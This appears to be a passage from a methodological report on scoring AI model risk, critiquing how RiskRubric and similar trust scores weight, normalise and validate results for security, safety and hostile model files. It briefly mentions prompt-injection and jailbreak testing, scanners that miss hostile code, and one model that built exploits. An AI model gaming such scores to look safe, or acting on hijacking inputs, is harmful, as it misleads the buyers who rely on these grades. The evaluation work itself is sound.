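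Catteddu mentions a formula but does not give it. A weighted average is the simplest formula that fits percentage weights, but its use here is an assumption. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) also involves impact, likelihood, normalisation and "dynamic risk weighting", and version 2 adjusts the weights to the type of service, so the actual scores may differ from a simple weighted average.

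Suppose a model gets 40 for security and 95 for everything else. With version 1 weights, its average is:

0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 95 = 10 + 71.25 = 81.25

That is just above the median of 81 for the models graded by September 2025, and above the threshold of 75 that Hugging Face suggested for choosing models to buy or deploy. With version 2 weights, the same model would score 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 95 = 84, because security counts for less.

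The weighted geometric mean is less forgiving. Instead of adding the results, it raises each one to the power of its weight and multiplies them:

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Under version 1 weights this gives 95^0.75 × 40^0.25, or about 76.5. The model still passes the threshold, so switching to a geometric mean would not be enough to reject it. The difference between the rules grows as the weak pillar gets weaker:

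| Rule | Security 40 | Security 15 | Security 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 average | 81.25 | 75 | 71.25 |
| Version 2 average | 84 | 79 | 76 |
| Version 1 geometric mean | 76.5 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Worst pillar | 40 | 15 | 0 |

With the version 2 weights, a model that scored zero for security and 95 on everything else would still pass a threshold of 75. A company that knew about the security score would be unlikely to use the model for an agent that reads customers' email.

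Statisticians call this effect compensation. It is a central subject of the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to indexes that rank countries. According to the handbook, people usually choose weights to express importance, but in an average the weights determine how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. Under RiskRubric's version 1 weights, a loss of 9 points on security lowers the overall score by 2.25 points, and a gain of 15 points on transparency raises it by the same amount. A publisher could therefore offset weaker resistance to attacks by disclosing more about its training data.

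The handbook illustrates the alternative with two imaginary countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 percent, while raising one of the second country's from 6 to 7 would increase its geometric mean by only 4 percent. A geometric mean gives a publisher more reason to fix a model's weakest area, whereas an average rises by the same amount for each point gained on a given pillar, whether that pillar was weak or strong.

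Under the worst-pillar rule, a high score in one pillar can't make up for a low score in another, but the rule also ignores the weights. A model with 40 for transparency and 95 elsewhere would get 40, the same as the model with weak security. Few users would consider those two models equally risky. It makes more sense to set minimum scores only for the pillars where a failure would be unacceptable, and to average the rest.

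Another way to avoid trading points on one pillar for points on another is to rank first the model that beats each rival on most pillars. There may be no such model. Suppose models A, B and C rank in the order A, B, C on security; C, A, B on privacy; and B, C, A on safety. Then A beats B on two of the three pillars, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Giving points for rank always produces a total, but it makes each model's place depend on which other models are in the list. One of the handbook's examples ranks four countries on seven indicators. Country *a* comes first with 13 points, ahead of *b* with 12 and *c* with 11. Removing the last-placed country reverses the order to *c*, *b*, *a*, although nothing about those three has changed. On a leaderboard that awarded points this way, removing the last-placed model could also change which model comes first.

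### Who chooses the weights

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Equal weights are a judgement too, since they treat every criterion as worth the same, and they may have been chosen only because nobody had evidence for different ones. Version 2 of RiskRubric is close to equal weighting, with five pillars at 16 percent and one at 20.

Some organisations that supply the test results also help choose the scoring rules. Tumeryk is one of RiskRubric's scanner operators. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the version 2 concept paper and, according to Tumeryk, helped develop the updated scoring. The company knows the subject well, but it also has an interest in a method that suits its own tests.

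RiskRubric publishes its weights. Endor Labs says its final score is a weighted sum, with weights adjusted for "real-world relevance and risk impact", but doesn't publish the weights. Suppose one model scores 90 for security and 50 each for popularity, activity and operations, while another scores 40 for security and 80 for each of the rest. The first model gets the higher total only if security counts for more than 37.5 percent of it. Without the weights, a user who sees only the totals can't tell which kind of model the scoring favours.

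Even a decision to weight everything equally leaves a choice. Endor Labs uses 22 factors in four groups, so the scorer could make either the factors or the groups equal:

| Group | Factors | Share if factors are equal | Share if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 | 23% | 25% |
| Activity | 2 | 9% | 25% |
| Operations | 11 | 50% | 25% |
| Security | 4 | 18% | 25% |

If the groups had equal weight, the number of discussion posts would count for 12.5 percent of the total and the use of safetensors, a safer file format, for 6.25 percent.

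A company that can see the separate results can choose its own weights. In what the OECD calls budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the criteria, giving more to those that matter most. The OECD recommends this method for no more than 10 to 12 criteria, so RiskRubric's six pillars would be manageable. A hospital's staff might give 40 of 100 points to privacy, while a company that runs agents might give 40 to security.

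### How the scale changes the weights

How much a criterion affects the ranking depends as much on the spread of its scores as on its published weight. Suppose security scores, weighted at 25 percent, run from 80 to 90, while safety scores, weighted at 15 percent, run from 30 to 90. Two models' overall scores can then differ by at most 2.5 points because of security, but by up to 9 because of safety. In RiskRubric's 2025 results, safety scores varied more than those for any other pillar, so safety probably affected the ranking more than its 15 percent weight suggests.

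The scorer can change the spread by choosing how to turn a measurement into points, a step known as normalisation. Take three models with attack success rates of 5, 8 and 20 percent. Subtracting each rate from 100 gives scores of 95, 92 and 80. A common alternative, min-max normalisation, gives the best model 100 and the worst 0:

score = 100 × (highest rate − model's rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

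The scores become 100, 80 and 0. With a weight of 25 percent, the gap between the first two models is now worth 5 points in the total instead of 0.75.

Min-max scores also depend on the other models in the comparison. If somebody adds a fourth model with a success rate of 65 percent, the third model's score rises from 0 to 75, even though the model is no safer. Anyone tracking models over time should therefore use fixed endpoints.

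### Counting the same weakness twice

When two criteria measure the same trait, that trait gets their combined weight in the score. RiskRubric's security and safety ratings tend to rise together. If both measure a model's general readiness to refuse, that trait accounted for up to 40 percent of the version 1 score and will account for up to 36 percent of the version 2 score.

Statistics can point to such an overlap. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* treats a correlation above 0.95 as a sign that an indicator dominates an index, and one between −0.3 and 0.3 as a sign that it is under-represented. But a high correlation doesn't always justify removing a criterion. In one index of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether they measure one thing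 or two. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to instructions hidden in emails may also rise together, but a company that runs agents needs to know about both.

File scanners present a simpler case of the same issue. If PickleScan and ModelScan both flag a file because it imports `getattr`, they have found the same fact. A penalty sum that counted each alarm as a high finding would add 100 points on HighFlame's scale instead of 50. Grouping the alarms by cause before adding the penalties would prevent this.

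### What to do when a result is missing

Suppose that a model has no security result and scores 90 on RiskRubric's other five pillars. Under the version 1 weights, its total depends on what the scorer does about the gap:

| Treatment | Total |
|---|---|
| Count the missing result as 0 | 67.5 |
| Fill in 70, an assumed average for other models | 85 |
| Leave security out and rescale the other weights | 90 |

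Counting a missing test result as zero may penalize a harmless model that nobody has tested. Leaving it out gives publishers a reason to avoid tests that their models would fail, and filling in an average makes an unknown model look ordinary. Reporting the total as a range is the most honest option. If the other scores contribute 67.5 points and the missing security score could add anything from 0 to 25, the total lies between 67.5 and 92.5, and narrowing that range requires running the security test.

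Endor Labs lowers a model's score for missing details, which encourages publishers to supply them. A score that adds up penalties discourages them from doing so, because a file that the scanner can't read adds no penalty points unless the scorer counts a failed scan as a finding.

RiskRubric version 2's confidence index will address part of this problem, but the number of scanners behind a score doesn't show whether they agreed. Scores of 50, 80 and 95 from three scanners have the same average as three scores of 75. A user should trust the second result more, so the index would be more informative if it also reflected the spread of the scores.

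### Where one grade ends and the next begins

A letter grade adds another decision, because somebody has to choose the cut-offs. Hugging Face described scores of 50 to 67 as the C and D range in September 2025, and 54 percent of models had an A or a B. The median was 81, so the cut-off for a B was at most about 81. The model with 40 for security and 95 elsewhere had an overall score of 81.25, so it would have earned at least a B.

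Hugging Face called the results polarised, with most models in the safer range and another cluster in the C and D range. Moving a cut-off slightly changes few grades if it lies in the gap between two clusters, but a cut-off in the middle of a cluster can give different letters to nearly identical models. If a B started at 80, for instance, a model with 79.9 would get a C and one with 80.1 a B, though the difference could easily be chance. If security has a 25 percent weight and its score is 100 minus the percentage of attacks that succeed, then with 10 successes in 200 attacks, the uncertainty in the success rate alone gives the total score a 95 percent interval about 1.6 points wide.

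A scorer could instead grade by rank, for example by giving an A to the top tenth of models. The OECD warns that such bands give models different grades even when their scores barely differ. Each grade also depends on how other models score, so a model might drop from A to B because its competitors improved, or keep its A while every model on the list became easier to attack.

### Testing how much the choices matter

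The OECD recommends recalculating a composite score under other reasonable choices. The scorer removes criteria one at a time, allows for errors in the data, and tries different weights, scales and ways of combining results. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the final scores change, and sensitivity analysis shows which choice causes the change.

A small version of this test needs only two imaginary models. The uneven model has 40 for security and 95 on every other pillar, including Excessive Agency in version 2. The even model has 82 on every pillar:

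| Rule | Uneven model | Even model | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 average | 81.25 | 82 | Even |
| Version 2 average | 84 | 82 | Uneven |
| Version 1 geometric mean | 76.5 | 82 | Even |
| Version 2 geometric mean | 79.9 | 82 | Even |
| Worst pillar | 40 | 82 | Even |

Switching from version 1 to version 2 weights reverses the order of the averages, although neither model has changed. The order flips at a security weight of 23.6 percent. If all security weights from 15 to 30 percent seemed equally reasonable, the uneven model would come first for about 58 percent of them, so a leaderboard should mark the two averages as too close to rank.

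The even model gets 82 every time, because changing the weights doesn't change the average of six identical numbers. If a model's score moves a lot under different rules, its results are uneven, and its users should look at the separate pillars before relying on the total.

The European Commission's guide advises publishing scores and ranks with intervals that reflect these modelling choices. For the uneven model, "76 to 84" would be more informative than "81.25", even before allowing for errors in the tests.

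### The case for a single number

People who build indexes have long disagreed about whether to combine the indicators into one number. The OECD quotes a description of two groups, "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a summary can capture something real and attract attention that a long table would not. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The OECD does not take a side, but it requires the method to be transparent and warns that an opaque index may hide serious failings in some areas.

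The case for combining findings into one trust score rests on how people choose models. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, argues that developers work under constant pressure and are tempted to pick whatever is most popular or powerful. If they would otherwise choose by download count, even a crude grade may lead to better choices. A company with hundreds of requests to use new models also needs a quick way to decide which models an expert should examine first.

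A report can give a single number and still show the results behind it. Reavis describes a report card with a letter grade at the top, a score for each pillar below it, and the evidence below that. For prompt injection, the evidence includes transcripts in which the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its hidden instructions. Security teams can use these transcripts to design filters. This format answers much of the objection to averages, provided that people read the scores and evidence as well as the grade.

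Many won't, so the scorer should put the most important exceptions beside the grade. "B, security 40, privacy not tested" takes only a moment longer to read than "B". A company can also automate the check by requiring a total of at least 75 and a security score of at least 60. The uneven model would meet the first requirement under every average and geometric mean in the table, but it would always fail the second.

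## Testing whether a score is reliable and valid

However carefully a scorer chooses the weights, the result is of little use if it changes from run to run or measures the wrong thing. A publisher can check for these faults with five tests:

| Test | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Same result on a rerun | Repeated scores for the same files and settings |
| Agreement between raters | Scores from raters who worked separately on the same models |
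| Separation of bad models from good ones | Models with known faults, and similar models without them |
| Coverage of the named risk | A list of the risks the score claims to cover, and a record of which tests ran |
| Prediction of later incidents | Dated scores, and a list of incidents that came to light afterwards |

Reruns and agreement between raters are tests of reliability, and the other three are tests of validity.

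### Scoring the same model twice

If a scorer grades the same revision twice with the same settings and method, any difference is noise. How much noise is tolerable depends on how far apart the models are:

reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between reruns)

If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated runs of a single model have a standard deviation of 3, reliability is 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. But users often choose from a shortlist of similar models. If the true scores on the shortlist have a standard deviation of only 3, reliability falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5, so half of the variance in the scores the user sees is noise.

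The same noise affects letter grades. If a B starts at 80 and a model averages 81 over many runs, it will score below 80 in about 37 percent of runs, and two runs will give it different letters 47 percent of the time.

A scorer can make a score look more reliable by sending the same 200 prompts in every run with the model's randomness turned off. The score will hardly change between runs, but another 200 prompts of the same kind might give a different score. A good rerun study would therefore also draw new prompts.

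RiskRubric should have the data for such a study. The Cloud Security Alliance has described its models as "scored daily", and product lead Michael Machado said in the press release *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* that the framework could evaluate a model in minutes. If both statements are right, the Alliance could support its description of the scores as "consistent, transparent, and reproducible" by reporting how much the daily scores moved while a model's files stayed the same. Moonshot AI has published a similar figure for its much narrower test of tool calls, in which results from its own service matched each other 84 percent of the time.

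### How much CVSS raters disagree

Some criteria require human judgement, such as how well a publisher has documented a model or how much harm an attack would do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an earlier system from software security, also relies on human judgement to rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs a user's help, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

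Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom rated four common flaws. Part of a CVSS rating is deciding whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined this decision, about 60 percent of raters gave one answer and 40 percent the other, so two raters picked at random would agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50 percent expected if they had tossed coins.

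Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed the severity level of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings (43 percent) changed.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but more than 30 percent of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right. A score chosen this way reflects the rater's existing opinion, even though a formula produced it.

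Clear definitions would help model scores too. Raters could easily disagree about RiskRubric's transparency pillar, which its promoters have described in two different ways. The Cloud Security Alliance calls RiskRubric's assessments "automated, expert-verified". Automation removes some disagreement, but to test whether the experts agree, the Alliance would need two of them to assess the same evidence without seeing each other's marks.

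Most of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues considered the scores inconsistent, yet about 80 percent still found the system useful. It is reasonable to use inconsistent scores to set rough priorities, but harder to justify rejecting a model because it scored 79 instead of 80.

### Why a count of scanners doesn't measure agreement

RiskRubric's second version requires each scanner to produce stable scores on reruns "within reasonable bounds", according to Catteddu. This rule addresses the right problem, but the announcement doesn't specify how much variation is reasonable. A limit of 2 points would be demanding, but with a limit of 15, a model that scored 81, the 2025 median, could score 66 on a rerun, which is in the C and D range.

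The requirement to keep raw results for audit may be more valuable. An auditor who has the model's replies can score them again with a different judge to learn whether two scores differ because the replies changed or because the judges disagreed. But the rule doesn't require operators to publish the results.

The confidence index counts the scanners that contributed to a score, but a second scanner adds much less evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each scanner's errors have a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two scanners have a correlation ρ, then for *n* scanners:

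error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With σ at 10 points, the results are:

| Scanners | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of scanners would leave an error of 7.1 points. Some correlation is likely in RiskRubric because its scanners follow the same method. If that method omits an attack, they may all miss it.

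To measure agreement, the Alliance would need to have several scanners score the same models separately, then publish the differences. It should compare the points as well as the rankings. A scanner that scores every model 8 points lower than other scanners do will rank the models in the same order, but a model scored only by that scanner may get an undeserved C. If every scanner scored a common set of perhaps 30 models, the Alliance could detect this difference and correct for it.

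Two scanners can also agree on a wrong result. In the test by Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI and JFrog agreed on five of the seven files that both assessed, but two of the five were the harmless Keras files that both had flagged.

### The scorers' conflicts of interest

RiskRubric's disclosure rule covers a scanner operator's own products and those of its affiliates, but an operator may also have a financial interest in its customers' products. Tarre reports that Tumeryk, one of the operators, has launched a beta assessment service tied to RiskRubric. Its intended customers include AI developers and technology vendors. Tumeryk could therefore be paid by a company whose model it scores, and the rule as announced would not clearly require it to disclose the payment.

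PointGuard AI, another scanner operator, says it helped define how the framework should evaluate the security of MCP servers. The Alliance could compare scores from several scanners to check whether such interests bias them. If one operator's scores matched the others' on most models but were 5 points higher on its own customers' models, the Alliance would have good reason to investigate. It could run this check only if operators disclosed who pays them.

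### Separating known bad models from good ones

To test whether a score separates bad models from good ones, a researcher needs archived copies of models with known faults, each paired with a harmless model of similar type, age and popularity. Malicious uploads are often new and obscure, so without the pairing, a score that rises with downloads could pass the test by ranking them low, without detecting any faults. An attacker could then defeat the score by inflating the download count.

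The scorer then grades both models in each pair without knowing which is bad. A useless score would rank the bad model lower in about half of the pairs. If a score ranks the bad model lower in 40 of 50 pairs, its success rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 67 to 89 percent.

A composite score needs a separate set of pairs for each danger it is meant to cover, such as hostile files, planted backdoors and weak resistance to hidden instructions. Otherwise, excellent results on hostile files could hide a complete failure on backdoors.

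Catteddu writes that RiskRubric's first version showed that a structured, evidence-based score can express AI risk, and that the grades are useful in procurement. The announcement includes no comparison of known good and bad models to support either claim. Buyers may well find even an inaccurate grade useful because it speeds up a decision. If few of the models on RiskRubric's list have known faults, the Alliance could test the method on models in which researchers have planted faults.

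### Whether better security makes a model safer

Scores for different traits should measure different things, but RiskRubric's security and safety pillars both use adversarial prompts. Hugging Face reported that models with strong security also had better safety scores, and it credited the security for the difference. It gave no correlation coefficient, though its article links to a sheet of results from which a reader might calculate one.

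Hugging Face may be right about the cause, but the two scores could also be correlated because careful developers work on security and safety separately, or because the tests overlap. Suppose half of the variation in each score comes from a general readiness to refuse suspicious requests, and the rest is unrelated. The scores would then have a correlation of 0.5 even if security-specific defences did nothing for safety. With only 40 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0.5 would run from about 0.22 to 0.70.

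A better study would measure the two traits by different methods. For security, it could record whether an instruction hidden in an email makes an agent transfer money in a simulation. For safety, it could send harmful requests with no jailbreak and have a different judge grade the replies. If the correlation remained strong, shared prompts could not explain it. A developer could test cause and effect by training one model to resist hidden instructions and checking whether its safety results also improved.

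The two traits can come apart, as they did in GLM-5.2, which resisted public hijacking attacks but readily built exploits.

### Covering the risks that a score names

OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates open-source software projects, shows how a scorer can report gaps in coverage. It gives each of 18 security practices a mark from 0 to 10 and combines the marks in a weighted average. When the tool can't evaluate a practice, it records −1 and leaves that practice out of the average.

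*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports the share of missing check results beside the score. Research software had a median score of 2.9 with 22 percent of checks missing, while Apache Software Foundation projects had a median of 3.9 with 28 percent missing. Readers can therefore see that a higher share of missing checks does not explain research software's lower score. With the same figure beside a model's grade, users could see if half of the tests never ran.

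A check can also run but miss what it is meant to detect. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Scorecard check for whether a project specifies exact versions of the packages it depends on. The check searched build scripts but not the files where JavaScript and Python package developers usually record those versions, so a project could follow the practice and still get a poor mark.

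Three of Scorecard's checks used to give full marks when a project had nothing for them to examine. Scorecard now records −1 in such cases, according to *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025). Hugging Face could make a similar change for files in a format its scanners couldn't read, which it labeled "Safe".

A reviewer could audit a trust score's coverage by listing the risks a user would expect it to cover, based on its name, then recording which tests could detect each risk and how many models those tests were run on. A dashboard could shorten the result to "4 of 6 risks tested".

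### Scorecard ratings and reported vulnerabilities

The research on Scorecard also shows how hard it is to choose an outcome to judge a score against. Zahan and colleagues compared the ratings of 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages with the number of vulnerabilities reported in them. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although they had expected better-rated packages to have fewer. The relationship was weak, with the rating accounting for about 4 percent of the variation (R² = 0.04).

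A well-run project may report more vulnerabilities because it finds more of them. For example, a careful project that finds 80 percent of its 10 flaws will report 8, while a careless project that finds 10 percent of its 20 flaws will report 2. The careless project looks better on this measure, although it has twice as many flaws and 18 of them are undiscovered. Popularity also raises the count because heavily used packages attract more people who look for flaws, and the packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads.

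Another problem is that the study included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, out of almost 960,000 that had ratings. It therefore couldn't show whether packages with good ratings are more likely to have no reported vulnerabilities. It also compared ratings from a single date with vulnerabilities from each package's whole history.

Zahan and Williams used a larger sample of 146,951 JavaScript projects and controlled for age, size, downloads, and numbers of contributors and dependencies. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in packages a project relied on. This time, projects with higher ratings had fewer vulnerabilities.

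Open vulnerabilities are a better outcome measure of the risk to users, because a flaw no longer threatens users who have installed the fix. But one of Scorecard's 18 checks looks for open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams describe the overall rating as an average of all 18. If the rating in their analysis included that check, it was related to the outcome partly because both depend on open vulnerabilities. A cleaner test would compare the outcome with a rating that excludes that check.

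Someone validating a model score could easily repeat both mistakes. Counting reported flaws would penalise developers who pay outsiders to find them. Checking the score against a scanner's alarms would favour any score that already includes that scanner's results.

### Predicting later incidents

Researchers who study software flaws can test predictions against the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list, with dates, of flaws that attackers have used. They often compare CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

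*Ties at the Top* (2026) shows how to set up a fair comparison. It takes the scores from one date, excludes flaws already in the catalogue by then, and counts the ones added later. Without the exclusion, a system could get credit for raising a score after an attack had become public. The method still has a weakness, because a flaw may be listed long after the first attack.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that EPSS gave fewer than 20 percent of exploited flaws a probability above 0.5 at any time before they entered the catalogue. Another 22.4 percent had no EPSS score before then, which is a clear failure of coverage. The low share above 0.5 is weaker evidence against EPSS, because exploitation is rare and an accurate forecast will seldom exceed 0.5. For example, forecasts of 0.1 are correct if attackers exploit one in ten of the flaws that receive them.

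CVSS looks better in the same paper, where it scored 12 of 13 exploited flaws above 7 out of 10, but a system that rated every flaw as severe would have scored all 13 that high. A test of prediction therefore has to include flaws that nobody exploited. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a comparison of 600 flaws in which CVSS put too many in its high-priority categories and EPSS flagged very few.

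Some of the disagreement arises because CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood. A trust score's publisher should say what the score is meant to predict, such as malware in the files or successful attacks on an agent. These outcomes are also harder to find for models. Nguyen and colleagues note that there are no machine-readable security advisories for specific models, so researchers would probably have to compile their own list of incidents.

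### Why use is exposure and not proof of harm

The use of flagged models is much easier to count than incidents. Nguyen and colleagues traced 22.1 percent of flagged models to open-source projects and found 21,313 references to them across 5,040 repositories. These figures measure exposure, meaning how many projects a malicious model could reach.

Neither a reference nor a flag proves harm. The most widely referenced model, which Hugging Face made for testing software, appeared in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. Treating references as harm would make this test model look like the most dangerous on the list.

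No recurring coding pattern in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories verified a model's provenance. Some code did check a condition before loading a flagged model, such as whether a copy was already on the machine. The lack of a recurring provenance check is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code. But looking for recurring patterns would miss a rare check, and a company that vets models before its developers can use them may leave no trace in the code.

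Nguyen and colleagues came closer to measuring harm when they examined how programs load the models. They found 553 places where the code used a loading method susceptible to the reported problem, without a suitable safeguard. An attacker could exploit these places only if the model was flagged correctly, however many projects load it. Exposure therefore helps estimate how much damage a malicious model could do, but not whether a model is malicious.

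### How labels affect users' confidence

A label can affect users even if nobody has validated it. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners pairs of short programs that loaded a shared model and differed in a single setting. The researchers did not reveal that the survey was about security. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10:

| Setting | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on | Worried about hostile code when off | Worried about hostile code when on |
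|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 | 8 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 | 13 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant. The word "safe" may explain why the Keras setting had the larger effect, but its influence can't be separated from other differences between the settings. For example, the PyTorch setting requires the user to supply the model's code separately, which some participants may have considered a risk. The same research team found ways to run hostile code with Keras's safe mode on, so at least some of the added comfort was unjustified.

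Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said that a hub's scanners would reassure them, and an A on a dashboard may have a similar effect. But they were reporting how they expected to feel, not making a real choice, and only nine of the 53 listed cybersecurity as their main field. Researchers could test the effect of a grade by showing practitioners the same model with an A, with a B and a warning, or with no grade, then recording whether they choose it and which checks they still make.

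### A feasible validation study

Validating a score against real malware would require a very large sample. Ali and Case scanned about 369,000 uploads and described only four as real-world malware. At that rate, finding 80 cases would require scanning more than seven million uploads, over twice the number of models on Hugging Face. For a feasible study, researchers need a broader outcome, such as any upload that runs code with no role in loading or using the model. This would include harmless demonstrations, which they should also count separately.

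Ali and Case's results suggest that 200,000 new uploads would contain at least 80 such cases. A research team could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the version of each scoring method and publish the plan for the analysis before collecting any models.
2. Archive 200,000 new uploads, with each model's files, hash, page and download count one day after upload.
3. Look for cases over the next six months, using a tool that runs the models, the hub's removals and security companies' reports.
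4. For every case, draw ten other uploads at random from the same week.
5. Have two experts inspect all of these models without seeing any scores.
6. Score the archived copies and compare the results with the experts' verdicts.

One copy of ModelShield could scan the 200,000 uploads in about six weeks. With 80 cases and 800 comparison models, the team would have to score and inspect only 880 models. At 20 minutes per model, the two experts would need about 590 hours in total, which is realistic for a funded project.

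The random comparison models also provide a rough check for malicious uploads that the search missed. A trust score that uses ModelShield would have an unfair advantage because the same tool helped find the cases. The team should therefore report that score's results separately. It should also tell the hub about a malicious model as soon as the experts confirm it, since the archive will preserve the evidence.

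The natural baseline is Hugging Face's scan label, which users already get for free. The team could set the trust score's cut-off so that it flags as many of the 800 comparison models as the label does, then count how many of the 80 cases each one flags. Suppose the score flags 20 cases that the label misses, and the label flags 8 that the score misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that the score adds something. If many models share a letter grade, the cut-off may fall within that group, and the team would have to choose at random which of its models to flag. This would show how much information the letter grades discard.

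This design tests only the danger of hostile code. To test behaviour, the team could take 40 open-weight language models that already have scores, ask an independent group to write new hijacking scenarios for a simulated agent, and measure the share of attacks that succeed against each model. The team should compare the overall grade with the security pillar alone, because a company choosing a model for an agent has no reason to use the overall grade if the security pillar predicts attacks just as well.
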